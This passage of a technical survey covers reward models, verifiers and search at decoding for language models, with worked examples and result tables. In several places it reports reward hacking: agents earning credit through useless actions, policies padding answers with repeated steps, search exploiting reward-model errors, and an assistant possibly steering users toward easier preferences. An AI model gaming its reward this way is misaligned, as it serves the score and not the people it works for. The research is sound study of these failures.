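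HSRM uses hidden states that already exist, so no model has to read the text again. It needs roughly 100,000 times less computation per answer than a 7-billion-parameter PRM. It nearly matched that PRM in choosing among eight answers on GSM8K, but the PRM did better on harder problems, especially those from the AIME competition. On GSM8K, a network that used hidden states from the last layer chose correctly 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.2% for a network of similar size that read the text.

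HSRM reads steps but gives a single score to the whole answer, so it can't steer a search without changes. One of its experiments suggests why scoring single steps might be harder. When the generator was a model that deliberates before answering, HSRM ranked candidates much better using hidden states from the final answer alone than using those from the whole text. For the 4-billion-parameter generator, a correct candidate outranked an incorrect one with probability 0.88 instead of 0.67. During deliberation, a model may generate a wrong idea that it later drops, and its hidden state at that point is a poor predictor of how the answer will end. Li and Zhu note that a related method, ReProbe, does score single steps from internal features.

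The other shortcut is to use an existing model as the verifier. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) had a general language model judge candidate actions at each step of an agent's task, and success rose steadily as the number of candidates went from one to nine. In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. Their method, DM-PRM, uses this model to estimate the probability that each step made progress toward completing the task, without step labels or further training of the verifier.

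DM-PRM turns the probability $p$ into a credit by subtracting the average $p$ over all steps in the group of rollouts and dividing by the standard deviation, or by 0.1 if that is larger. If the average is 0.3 and the standard deviation 0.25, a step with $p=0.8$ gets a credit of +2. DM-PRM then adds a multiple of this credit to the step's advantage. The credit matters most when every rollout in a group fails, because GRPO then has no differences in outcome to learn from. At the start of training, every rollout failed in 9 of 16 groups in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and in 14 of 16 in WebShop, a simulated shopping site.

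With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, DM-PRM raised GRPO's success rate from 66.3% to 90.0% in ALFWorld rooms seen in training, from 63.7% to 92.9% in new rooms, and from 59.1% to 72.2% in WebShop. Calls to the yes-or-no model cost less than $20 per ALFWorld run. When a hand-written rule replaced that model, the agents learned to earn credit through actions that did not help with the task.

On WebShop, adding the progress scores directly to the advantage would have taught the agent to browse and not to buy. An untrained agent tends to choose the wrong options and buy the wrong product, so buying scored below average and searching scored above it. The team noticed this before training and compared each action only with others of the same kind, such as one purchase with another. The team also told the yes-or-no model whether each episode had succeeded. This is fair in training, where the outcome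 is known, but a search requires judging steps before the task is finished, and the results don't show how well the model would do that.

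## The case for searching at decoding, after RLHF is finished

RLHF usually stops before the policy earns as much reward as it could. Supporters of search at decoding argue that it can recover some of the remaining reward each time the model answers, without changing the model's weights. In *Don't throw away your value model!*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) make this argument for models trained with PPO. Developers usually discard PPO's value model after training, but the team uses it to guide a Monte Carlo tree search, a combination they call PPO-MCTS. They consider it better suited to this than an ordinary reward model because PPO trained it on partial texts and it predicts how this particular policy will finish them.

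Search also appeals to developers who can't afford to fine-tune a large model. In *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) note that a small reward model can steer a large frozen policy, and that developers can reuse the reward model with other policies.

### How PPO-MCTS picks a token

PPO-MCTS builds a small search tree before it writes each token. Each node is a partial text, and each branch is a possible next token. It runs 10 to 50 simulations per token, depending on the task, and each goes through the four stages of MCTS.

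In the selection stage, the program starts from the current text and, at every fork, follows the token $a$ with the highest

$$Q(s,a)+c\,\pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s')}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the current estimate of the reward after adding token $a$ to text $s$, and $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability the trained policy gives that token. $N(s)$ is the number of visits to $s$, and $N(s')$ is the number of visits to $s'$, the text with the token added. The constant $c$ scales the second term, the exploration bonus.

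When the program reaches an unexplored text, it adds the most probable next tokens as new branches (expansion), and the value model scores the text once (evaluation). The program doesn't write the answer to the end, because that would take too long. If the text is finished, the program can use the actual reward. In three of the four tasks, the team assumed the reward was unavailable at decoding and used the value model for finished texts too.

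In the backup stage, the program carries the score back up the path:

$$Q(s,a)=-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}+\gamma\,\bar V(s').$$

$\bar V(s')$ starts as the value model's score for $s'$ and later becomes the visit-weighted average $Q$ of the branches below it. The factor $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The first term is the KL penalty for a single token. At β = 0.15, a token that is twice as probable under the trained policy as under the reference policy gets a penalty of 0.15 × ln 2 ≈ 0.10. The search therefore applies the same penalty for drifting from the reference policy as training did. Often a developer can't compute this term, for instance because the reference policy or the final β is missing. The program then drops it, which Liu and colleagues warn increases the risk of reward hacking.

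After the last simulation, the program chooses each token with probability proportional to $N^{1/\tau}$, where $N$ is the token's visit count. As the temperature $\tau$ approaches zero, the probability of choosing the most visited token approaches one.

### Fifty simulations on the example

MCTS normally starts $Q$ at zero for branches that it has not yet visited. Liu and colleagues start it at the value of the parent text instead, and the problem with three first steps shows why. Treat each first step as one token, ignore the KL penalty, and let a correct answer earn 100 points. The bare problem then has a value of 42, and steps A, B and C lead to values of 20, 70 and 90. The team's own $Q$ values also ran into the tens. With their settings for the sentiment task, $c=8$ and 50 simulations, and assuming that longer texts on a branch have the same value as its first step, the search begins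 as follows:

| $Q$ starts at | Simulation | A's score | B's score | C's score | Branch visited | Value found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 (parent's value) | 1 | 46.8 | 44.4 | 42.8 | A | 20 |
| 42 (parent's value) | 2 | 23.4 | 45.4 | 43.1 | B | 70 |
| 42 (parent's value) | 3 | 24.2 | 72.1 | 43.4 | B | 70 |
| 0 | 1 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 | A | 20 |
| 0 | 2 | 23.4 | 3.4 | 1.1 | A | 20 |
| 0 | 3 | 22.8 | 4.2 | 1.4 | A | 20 |

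A's first score in the top row is 42 + 8 × 0.6 × √1 / 1 = 46.8. The program visits A and finds that it is worth only 20, less than the 42 assumed for the other two, so it visits B next. B is worth more than 42 and receives the remaining 49 visits. The program writes B at a temperature near zero, and writes it with probability √49 / (√49 + √1) = 87.5% at the team's starting temperature of 2.

When $Q$ starts at zero, A's value of 20 is higher than the initial zeros of the two untested steps. A therefore receives all 50 visits, and B would not receive its first until simulation 74. The program uses 50 evaluations and still selects the step that the policy already preferred.

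Starting at the parent's value doesn't guarantee the best step either. The search never visits C, even though C is worth more than B, because C's assumed value of 42 plus a small bonus stays well below B's 70. A larger $c$ would lead the search to C, but also to more visits to poor branches. In the team's tests on positive sentiment, starting at the parent's value with $c=8$ produced the desired sentiment in 86.7% of texts, while starting at zero did so in 78.8% at $c=8$, 79.7% at $c=16$ and 74.0% at $c=32$. The zero start also made the texts repetitive, with only 36% of two-word sequences distinct at $c=8$, compared with 79% for the parent's value.

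### Results on four tasks

| Task | Measure | PPO alone | PPO-MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a negative text positively | Texts with the desired sentiment | 52.4% | 86.7% |
| Continue a positive text negatively | Texts with the desired sentiment | 65.3% | 91.1% |
| Avoid toxic text | Worst toxicity in 25 samples, averaged over prompts | 0.188 | 0.124 |
| Write facts that help a second model answer questions | Second model's accuracy | 58.7% | 59.1% |
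| Helpful and harmless chatbot | Reward model's score | 1.718 | 1.753 |

The largest gains came from the sentiment and toxicity tasks, where GPT-2-large, a small model from 2019, wrote at most 20 tokens. People comparing the texts also preferred those written with search on the main criterion, by 49% to 27% for positive sentiment, 47% to 29% for negative sentiment and 27% to 19% for low toxicity, with ties making up the rest. But they found the search texts less relevant to the prompt in the sentiment tasks, by 44% to 37% for positive and 50% to 30% for negative. In the third task, the second model scored 55.1% without generated facts, so search raised the gain from the facts from 3.6 to 4.0 percentage points.

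Of the four tasks, the chatbot is the closest to ordinary RLHF, because its reward model was trained on human comparisons of assistant answers. On this task, the reward rose by only 0.04 and the win rate in human evaluation was five percentage points higher. The evidence for PPO-MCTS is therefore strong for short texts with one simple goal, but much weaker for general assistants.

For positive sentiment, the team also compared the search with other ways of raising the reward. Perplexity measures how unlikely the text is under another language model, so lower perplexity suggests more fluent text.

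| Method | Desired sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 52.4% | 3.57 |
| Best-of-50, chosen by the value model | 51.5% | 3.56 |
| Best-of-N, chosen by the reward model | 72.2% | 3.58 |
| Value model scores each next token, no tree | 62.5% | 4.94 |
| Tree search with the reward model as the value model | 81.0% | 3.80 |
| PPO for 500 steps instead of 100 | 75.5% | 3.87 |
| PPO for about 1,000 steps | 86.3% | 4.12 |
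| PPO-MCTS | 86.7% | 3.42 |
| PPO for 500 steps, then tree search | 96.2% | 3.72 |

The value model was useless for choosing among finished texts, so the main best-of-N comparison overstates the search's advantage. Best-of-N selection with the reward model achieved more than half of the search's improvement. About ten times as much training matched the search's success rate but produced less fluent text. The last row is the best evidence that training doesn't achieve all the reward available: even after five times as many training steps, search raised success from 75.5% to 96.2%. However, by the team's simple estimate, 50 simulations per token make decoding 100 times slower, before any savings from reusing parts of the tree.

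### Beam search and greedy search over steps

For long reasoning, developers often search over whole steps instead of tokens. *Beam search* keeps a fixed number of partial answers, samples several next steps for each, scores all the results and keeps the best. With eight partial answers and eight continuations of each, it scores 64 candidates per round.

Even a small beam would help in the example. Suppose the program samples four first steps, a value verifier keeps the best, and the policy finishes the answer without further search. C is among the four samples 34% of the time, B is the best available 53% of the time, and all four are A 13% of the time. Success rises from 42% to 70%, and the program generates three extra first steps. Best-of-4 reached 89%, but it needed four complete answers and an exact checker to identify a correct one.

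*Let's reward step by step* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses a greedy search that can backtrack. Its PRM, trained on the human labels in PRM800K, marks each new step as positive, neutral or negative. The program accepts the first positive step it samples. If it reaches its sampling limit without finding one, it takes a neutral step. If all the samples were negative, it goes back one step and tries again. After a set number of rounds, it stops searching and the policy completes the answer.

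If a verifier always rejected A and always accepted B and C, this rule would raise success on the example to 75%, given enough samples. If the verifier wrongly accepted A one time in ten, success would be 68%. The rule depends heavily on positive marks being reliable. Ma and colleagues chose it because their PRM was most accurate on those marks, though its precision was still below 90%.

The measured gains were small. With WizardMath-13B, a 2023 language model for math, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 65.4% on GSM8K and from 10.4% to 13.7% on MATH. The weaker LLaMA2-7B gained only 0.5 and 0.2 points. For code, the team trained another PRM by changing single operators in correct programs and running unit tests on them. With this PRM, a 7-billion-parameter model's HumanEval score rose from 36.6% to 41.5%, or eight more problems out of 164. The team also tried breadth-first search and MCTS, which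 explored more but didn't improve the results much.

Ma and colleagues suggest that search helps little if the policy is too weak to write good steps or much stronger than the verifier. Their PRM did help identify correct solutions. When LLaMA2-13B sampled ten solutions per MATH problem, 4.25% of all solutions were correct, compared with 14.4% of those in which the PRM marked no step as negative. The second figure excludes problems where every solution had a negative step, so it probably covers easier problems.

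### Search with an exact checker

An exact checker avoids the false positives of a learned verifier. *VerMCTS* (Brandfonbrener, Henniger and colleagues, 2024) builds a tree search around Dafny and Coq, two languages for writing a program together with a proof that it meets its specification. A language model writes one line of Dafny or one Coq command at a time. The checker returns +1 if the program so far passes, −1 if it fails, and 0 if the latest part is too incomplete to check. The model keeps writing until the score is +1 or −1. If the new text passes, the search adds it to the tree; otherwise, it discards the text and records −1 for the parent node.

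The search can safely discard a partial program that fails the check, because no continuation can fix it. A partial program that passes may still fail later, so its score of +1 is an upper bound on its true value. In the version of the example where A is valid but clumsy, B contains an error and C is valid and neat, the checker would reject B at once but score A and C the same. The search would discover A's weakness only by extending it. Each node also has an extra branch that starts at a value of 0, and choosing it makes the model write another alternative, which keeps the search from getting stuck with a few poor options.

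The team tested the method on 15 problems, such as writing a function that reverses a list and proving that reversing twice restores the original. To make sure the model had proved the requested statement and not an easier one, they added a second lemma, hidden from the model, that relied on the first. With a budget of 5,000 tokens, the search solved problems about 30 percentage points more often than repeated sampling of whole programs. On Dafny its success rate was four times as high, and on Coq repeated sampling never succeeded. The second-best method was a version of MCTS that finished each program before checking it. Showing the model its error messages worked worst, possibly because the 34-billion-parameter model had little training on these languages.

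Every method failed on one Dafny problem and three Coq problems at that budget. The Dafny checker often couldn't find an error in a function until the whole function was written, and checking Coq command by command helped little with longer proofs that needed planning.

### Reward models on unfinished answers

Most requests to a chatbot have no formal specification, so the obvious scorer for a search is the reward model from RLHF. But its training loss depends only on the scores of whole answers, and Rashid and colleagues prove that a reward model can minimise this loss while giving partial answers any scores at all. In their example, every unfinished answer scores zero and the full reward appears at the last token. A search guided by these scores would produce the same text as the unguided policy until the final token.

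Real reward models do only slightly better. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, took pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about chatbots, and cut both answers at the same point. The reward model scored the beginning of the preferred answer higher in 57% of pairs when the cut came after five tokens, and in 60% when it came after 50. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) cut answers in half, and standard reward models picked the better answer between 48% and 60% of the time. The same models picked the better answer 84% to 94% of the time when they scored whole answers.

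Some of this is unavoidable, because five tokens contain little information about an answer. When Xie and colleagues used GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 as judges instead of humans, the models also favoured the beginning of the preferred answer less than 65% of the time after 50 tokens. But when Nikulkov trained reward models to predict the final score at every token, the best of them picked the better answer in 88.9% of pairs from the first halves alone.

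A developer who trains such a scorer must first decide what the score of a partial answer means. It could be the average reward of the policy's completions, which a value model predicts. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) instead proposes the reward of the best possible completion. A third definition follows from RLHF's KL-penalised objective. Reproducing the ideal policy one step at a time requires multiplying each step's reference probability by the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference policy's completions. The corresponding score is $\beta\log\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}]$, which approaches the average reward when β is large and the best reward when β is small.

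| Meaning of the score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Score for the ideal RLHF policy, β = 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Reward of the best completion | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The middle row gives the earlier result that the ideal policy still starts with A 29% of the time. The score in the bottom row is the same for every step, since a correct answer exists after each of them. The best completions may differ more in preference tasks, where rewards take many values, but scoring steps this way is useful only if the search can find those completions.

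Xie and colleagues propose a stricter condition, *score consistency*. If one whole answer scores at least as high as another, then every beginning of the first must score at least as high as the equally long beginning of the second. They prove that a search guided by consistent scores can find the best answer. However, the condition is too strict to be useful. A correct answer through A scores higher than a wrong answer through C, so A must score at least as high as C. The reverse also holds, because a correct answer can go through C and a wrong one through A. The two steps must therefore have equal scores, which can't guide the search's choice between them.

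### Training a reward model on fragments

SP-PRM, the training method that Xie and colleagues use in practice, is looser than their condition. It takes pairs of answers from preference data, cuts both answers in each pair at the same random points, and labels the beginning of the preferred answer as the better one. Rashid and colleagues had already used such labels and proved that, with unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible model trained on them learns the probability that an answer with one beginning is preferred to an answer with the other.

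SP-PRM adds a second reward model, trained on whole answers, to filter the pairs. This model scores both beginnings, and the program drops the pair if the scores disagree with the label. The remaining pairs get more weight when the gap between the two scores is larger. A gap of 0.1 gives a weight of 1.4, and a gap of 3 gives a weight of 5.2. Models trained on whole answers score fragments badly, but Xie and colleagues defend using one as a filter because such models agree with GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 about fragments more than 65% of the time. Without the filter, beam search did worse than with the original reward model, and one guided recipe for scrambled eggs broke down into repeated words.

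The chatbot columns below show how often GPT-4 judged the answers at least as good as those of unguided Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The mathematics columns show the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K.

| Method | Chatbot, original reward model | Chatbot, SP-PRM | Mathematics, original reward model | Mathematics, SP-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward added to each token's score | 52.7% | 55.3% | 55.0% | 61.0% |
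| Beam search over 30-token chunks | 66.0% | 70.3% | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Best-of-16 | 67.3% | 71.3% | 70.5% | 72.5% |
| Best-of-64 | 70.3% | 75.0% | not reported | not reported |

Without guidance, the math model scored 61.5%. Guiding it token by token with the original reward model cut this to 55.0%, so inaccurate scores for partial responses can be worse than no scores. SP-PRM recovered nearly all of the loss. On the chatbot task, it improved results in 11 of 12 comparisons across two models and six search methods. The individual differences are less certain. The reported percentages are all multiples of a third of a point, which suggests about 300 prompts and a standard error of roughly 2.6 points. The reward models also became only slightly better at judging partial responses. After training, they ranked 50-token beginnings correctly in at most about 65% of pairs.

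In the same results, GPT-4 preferred best-of-64 answers to those from beam search with eight partial answers and eight continuations, which generates about as many tokens. Yet beam search reached a higher average reward with SP-PRM on the 8-billion-parameter model, 3.73 compared with 3.24 for best-of-64. This suggests that the search was partly exploiting errors in the reward model, a danger that may grow when RLHF has already optimised the policy against that reward model.

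Nikulkov's method adds two terms to the usual loss. One pulls the score at each token towards the final score, and the other towards the score at the next token. In a 14-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy on half-answers rose from 60.1% to 88.7%, and accuracy on whole answers did not fall. When a list of Fibonacci numbers had a 10 in place of an 8, the score dropped sharply at the 10. But predicting preferences from partial answers is a different skill from finding errors. A version trained on mathematics scored 44.9 on ProcessBench, far below the best verifiers trained on step labels.

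Other methods do not need a new scorer. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) applies existing PRMs to fixed-length blocks of tokens. *REAR* (2026) derives a preference score by comparing the policy with and without a written description of the preference in its prompt, and uses that score in best-of-N and tree search.

### Whether PPO's value model can compare steps

Saving the value model makes sense only if it ranks good next steps above bad ones. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model they trained with PPO on MATH problems. They sampled five possible next steps from the same point, estimated the true value of each from 256 rollouts, and checked whether PPO's value model gave the best step the highest value. For most of training, it did so about one time in five, the rate expected by chance. It also gave high values to some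 partial solutions from which the policy almost never succeeded, and its errors grew towards the end of a solution.

This value model was well trained by the standard measure, because it explained 70% to 90% of the variance in reward. A model can do well on this measure and still rank steps poorly, because success rates differ much more between problems than between alternative steps in one problem. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.35 between problems and 0.05 between steps. A model that predicted only each problem's average would explain 0.35² / (0.35² + 0.05²) = 98% of the variance in value, but it would miss the 2% that search depends on and rank steps no better than chance.

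Most steps in these solutions barely changed the chance of success, so the best of the five must sometimes have been nearly tied with another. But ties can't explain the whole result, because estimates from a few fresh rollouts identified the best step far more reliably on the same test.

Liu and colleagues' chatbot results fit this finding. When their value model scored each possible next token without tree search, the average reward fell from 1.72 to 0.89. PPO-MCTS probably did better because it searches further ahead and averages many evaluations. The sentiment task was also easier for a value model than mathematics, since a single word can determine the tone of a 20-token text.

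Supporters of search can reply that the problem is how PPO trains its value model, and that developers can train a better one separately. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* does this by alternating between the usual Bradley–Terry loss on whole answers and a loss that ties the score of each partial answer to that of its best extension. Developers have also trained value models on large sets of rollouts to guide searches through long reasoning. Training a separate model removes part of the original appeal, which was that developers could reuse the value model from RLHF, although those who use GRPO or DPO never had one to reuse.

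## The case for rewarding correct steps during training

Searching during generation requires a verifier whenever the model is used. Supporters of step rewards would use the verifier only in training, so that the policy learns to take good steps without it. Step rewards show which parts of an answer led to its result. Because good steps are no longer penalized when the final answer is wrong, the policy should need fewer rollouts to learn. Its reasoning should also become sounder, since wrong steps lose reward even when the final answer is right.

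### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model on GSM8K and measured two error rates. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution has at least one wrong step. People judged trace error on 200 solutions per model. For example, one problem was to find how many face masks a man uses every two days if he uses six a day. The model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and got the right answer, 12.

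For each problem, the model wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model helped choose one.

| How the policy learned | Chosen with | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome rewards only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome rewards only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
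| Outcome reward model's scores | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then outcome reward model's scores | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then PRM's scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Outcome rewards gave nearly the same final-answer error as imitation while using one to four tokens of human input per question instead of hundreds, but the policy trained on them made far more reasoning errors. The last two rows give less support to step labels, because a reward model trained only on final answers did as well as the PRM. It predicted at every step whether the final answer would be right, and its predictions matched people's step labels 85% of the time and the outcome labels it was trained on 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a wrong step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics,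 where a bad step can help to earn a good result.

The comparison is rough. The PRM had human labels on only 1,560 solutions and started from the outcome model's parameters, which may be why the two performed alike. Its trace error of 3.8% would be 0.5% if both raters had to object to a step, or 7.1% if just one did. The PRM's scores also influenced training indirectly. At each step the program sampled 96 candidates and kept the one with the highest score, and the team then fine-tuned the policy on the finished solutions.

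Uesato and colleagues also make a safety argument, which they did not test. An assistant rewarded for a user's overall satisfaction can raise its reward by steering the user towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action on its own merits, the action's later effects on the user add nothing to the reward. However, the judges must understand the actions. A program can measure a computer chip's power consumption and area, but judging each decision in the chip's layout takes an expert.

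### Giving each step its own reward

In the group of ten answers described earlier, GRPO gave every token of the lucky answer that began with A an advantage of +1.22. With exact step advantages, the choice of A gets −0.22 in all six answers that begin with it, while B gets +0.28 and C gets +0.48. The later steps in the lucky answer raised the chance of success from 0.2 to 1, so they share an advantage of +0.80.

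A shared reward gives the same expected update as exact step advantages. With the policy's success rate of 0.42 as the baseline, an answer through A earns +0.58 one time in five and −0.42 four times in five, which averages −0.22. Exact step advantages remove this random variation, so the policy can learn the difference between B and C from a few answers instead of about 160, but it could learn the same things from enough outcome rewards.

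### Why step scores can't simply be added up

Suppose a verifier scores each step between 0 and 1, and an answer's reward is the sum. A solution with five steps scored 0.9 each earns 4.5 points, and the same solution spread over ten such steps earns 9. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports this failure in practice, where policies earned very high returns by repeating unnecessary steps. The problem was known in reinforcement learning long before language models. In one case, a simulated cyclist learned to ride in circles because it was rewarded for riding towards its goal and not penalized for riding away.

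Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the standard remedy. The designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and rewards a move from $s$ to $s'$ with

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. A cyclist who returns to the starting point then gains nothing from the trip. With $\gamma=1$, the intermediate terms cancel, and a whole answer earns the potential of its last state minus that of its first, however many steps lie between. Ng and colleagues proved that adding such rewards never changes which policy is best, and that any other added reward can do so unless the designer knows more about the task.

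The step advantages in the example have this form, with the policy's success rate as the potential. A correct answer through A earns −0.22 + 0.80 = 0.58, and one through C earns 0.48 + 0.10 = 0.58. Padding either answer with empty steps adds nothing to its total. The guarantee holds even if the potential is a poor estimate, as long as the potential of a finished answer is constant or depends only on whether the answer is correct. If a finished answer's potential is instead a learned verifier's score, that score remains in the total and the policy can still optimize for it.

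Several practical methods follow the same idea. *On Designing Effective RL Reward* drops the last step's reward and uses differences between the scores of adjacent steps, which limits the total reward. *Stop Summation* (2025) values a step by the lowest reward from that point on. If the remaining rewards are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the value is 0.3, and extra steps can't raise it.

### Progress measured with a second policy

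Until 2024, automated step rewards had improved on outcome rewards by only 1–2%. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that developers were measuring progress with the wrong policy. Their method credits a step $a$ taken from partial answer $s$ with

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)+\alpha A^{\mu}(s,a).$$

$Q^{\pi}$ is the chance that the policy being trained, $\pi$, succeeds after the step. $A^{\mu}$ is how much the step changes the success rate of a second policy $\mu$, the *prover*, and $\alpha$ is the weight on $A^{\mu}$.

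If the prover is the policy itself, the second term only rescales the expected update. $Q^{\pi}$ and $A^{\pi}$ differ only by the success rate before the step, which is the same for every step the policy could take from there and so doesn't affect the expected update. With α = 1, the credits for A, B and C become −0.44, +0.56 and +0.96, which has the same expected effect as doubling the learning rate. An accurate estimate of the policy's own advantages might still help by reducing noise, since this argument covers only expected updates.

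A different prover can distinguish between steps after which the policy's success rates are similar. Suppose that on a harder problem the policy succeeds 2%, 7% and 9% of the time after steps A, B and C. Setlur and colleagues suggest using best-of-K versions of the policy as provers. With an exact checker, such a prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-q)^K$, where $q$ is the policy's own success rate after the same step.

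| Prover | Success after A | After B | After C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 2% | 7% | 9% |
| Best-of-4 | 8% | 25% | 31% |
| Best-of-32 | 48% | 90% | 95% |
| Best-of-256 | 99.4% | 100% | 100% |

Best-of-4 more than triples the gap between A and C. Best-of-256 almost erases it, because a prover that succeeds from any point has the same success rate after a good step as after a useless one. When the team used a strong prover's success rate as the reward for each step, the policy learned only to rephrase the question.

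For an idealised update with a small learning rate $\eta$, Setlur and colleagues prove that the policy's improvement is at least proportional to

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\operatorname{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\mu}(s,a)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\mu}(s,a)\,A^{\pi}(s,a)\big]\Big].$$

The first term is large when the prover's success rate varies a lot between the policy's possible steps. The second is negative when the prover and the policy do better after different steps. Neither requires the prover to be stronger than the policy.

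The second term matters because this method loses the guarantee of Ng and colleagues. $A^{\mu}$ is a difference of potentials. If the algorithm credited each step with its own progress and all later progress, the terms would cancel and the prover would drop out of the expected update. Setlur and colleagues credit a step only with its own progress, so a badly matched prover can push the policy toward worse steps. Suppose the prover succeeded 90% of the time after B but only 30% after C. With α = 1, B would score 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6 and C would score 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2, so training would favour B, the worse step.

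The team trained verifiers to predict the prover's advantages and used the predictions as rewards for Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on MATH. Both models scored more than seven percentage points higher than versions trained on outcome rewards alone, and the smaller one needed about a sixth as many samples to reach the same accuracy. The fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both, even though each policy surpassed it early in training. The step rewards also kept the policy's answers more varied. With 64 or more attempts per problem, the smaller outcome-trained policy solved fewer problems than the fine-tuned model without reinforcement learning, while the policy with step rewards solved more.

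### A verifier that learns alongside the policy

The verifiers in *Rewarding Progress* stay fixed while the policy's outputs change. PRIME, the method in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui et al., 2025), updates its verifier in every round. PRIME uses the implicit reward described earlier, which compares a step's probability under a trained model with its probability under the reference model.

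The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes PRIME's training procedure. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, and an exact checker marks each one right or wrong. PRIME first trains the implicit verifier on these marks, then uses it to score the tokens of the same answers. The policy's advantage combines these token scores with the outcome reward, and each answer's baseline is the average of the other answers in its group. If two of four answers are correct, a correct one has an outcome advantage of 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67 and a wrong one has 0 − 2/3 ≈ −0.67.

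The updates need no labels beyond the outcomes that training already requires. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which introduced the implicit reward, extra training on Math-Shepherd's step labels didn't improve the verifier. Padding an answer doesn't automatically raise its reward, because the verifier's training depends only on the answer's total score.

PRIME, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the base model, raised the average score on reasoning benchmarks by 15.1% over the fine-tuned model that training began with. It beat Qwen's instruction-tuned version on seven benchmarks with a tenth of the training data. These comparisons show that the method as a whole works, but outcome rewards alone would have produced part of the 15.1%. An implicit verifier was also poor at finding errors on ProcessBench, so it may help more by spreading credit more smoothly than by identifying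 wrong steps.

### ScalePRM and its four rewards

PRIME needs correct answers to check against. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier without them. They sampled eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems and had Qwen3-32B check every solution 16 times, step by step. The majority verdict on each step became its label. For each solution, they picked one written check that agreed with the majority on every step, and they fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on about 63,000 such checks.

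Voting raised agreement with the team's own annotations from 76% of steps to 89%. If the 16 checks had erred independently, the majority would have been right nearly 99% of the time, so the checker must repeat many of its errors. A verifier trained on the majority labels scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 63.9 for one trained on single checks and 66.4 for one whose labels came from a checker with access to the correct answer. That access helped, but the checker also tended to approve flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly.

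For reinforcement learning, the team used a version that writes its reasons before marking each step and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. They tried four ways of turning its output into a reward for a GRPO policy. In the table, $y$ is 1 if the verdict is "correct" and 0 otherwise, and $k$ is the number of the solution's $n$ steps that passed. The last column is for a solution with four good steps out of five, a negative verdict and a below-average reward.

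| Reward | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Process-aware | $y$, the same for every token | 0 |
| Step-augmented | $0.4\,k/n+0.6\,y$, the same for every token | 0.32 |
| Selective advantage | Process-aware advantage, set to zero on good steps in bad solutions and on bad steps in good ones | Only the bad step is penalised |
| Global step reward | 0.8 × process-aware advantage + 0.2 × sum of normalised step scores from this step on, with raw scores of $\pm 1/n$ | Raw scores of +0.2 four times and −0.2 once |

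Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 34.5% on six mathematics benchmarks before reinforcement learning, 43.9% after training with rewards based on exact answer checking, and 47.4% after training with process-aware rewards. On each of two benchmarks, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, process-aware rewards led exact answer checking by one problem out of 30, but the overall lead stayed about the same when the team averaged 16 attempts per problem.

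The 47.4% is often less relevant to step rewards than it looks, because the process-aware reward uses only the final verdict. Every token in a solution still gets the same advantage. The result favours *checking* steps before judging an answer, and says little about paying for them one by one. The team compared the alternatives on a smaller set, MATH-500 and the two AIME tests:

| Verifier | Reward | Average accuracy |
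|---|---|---|
| Step verifier with written reasons | Selective advantage | 44.0% |
| Step verifier with written reasons | Global step reward | 41.2% |
| Step verifier with written reasons | Process-aware | 41.1% |
| Exact check of the final answer | Outcome | 38% |
| Step verifier without reasons | Process-aware | 34.0% |
| Verifier that judges only the whole answer | Verdict | 33.5% |

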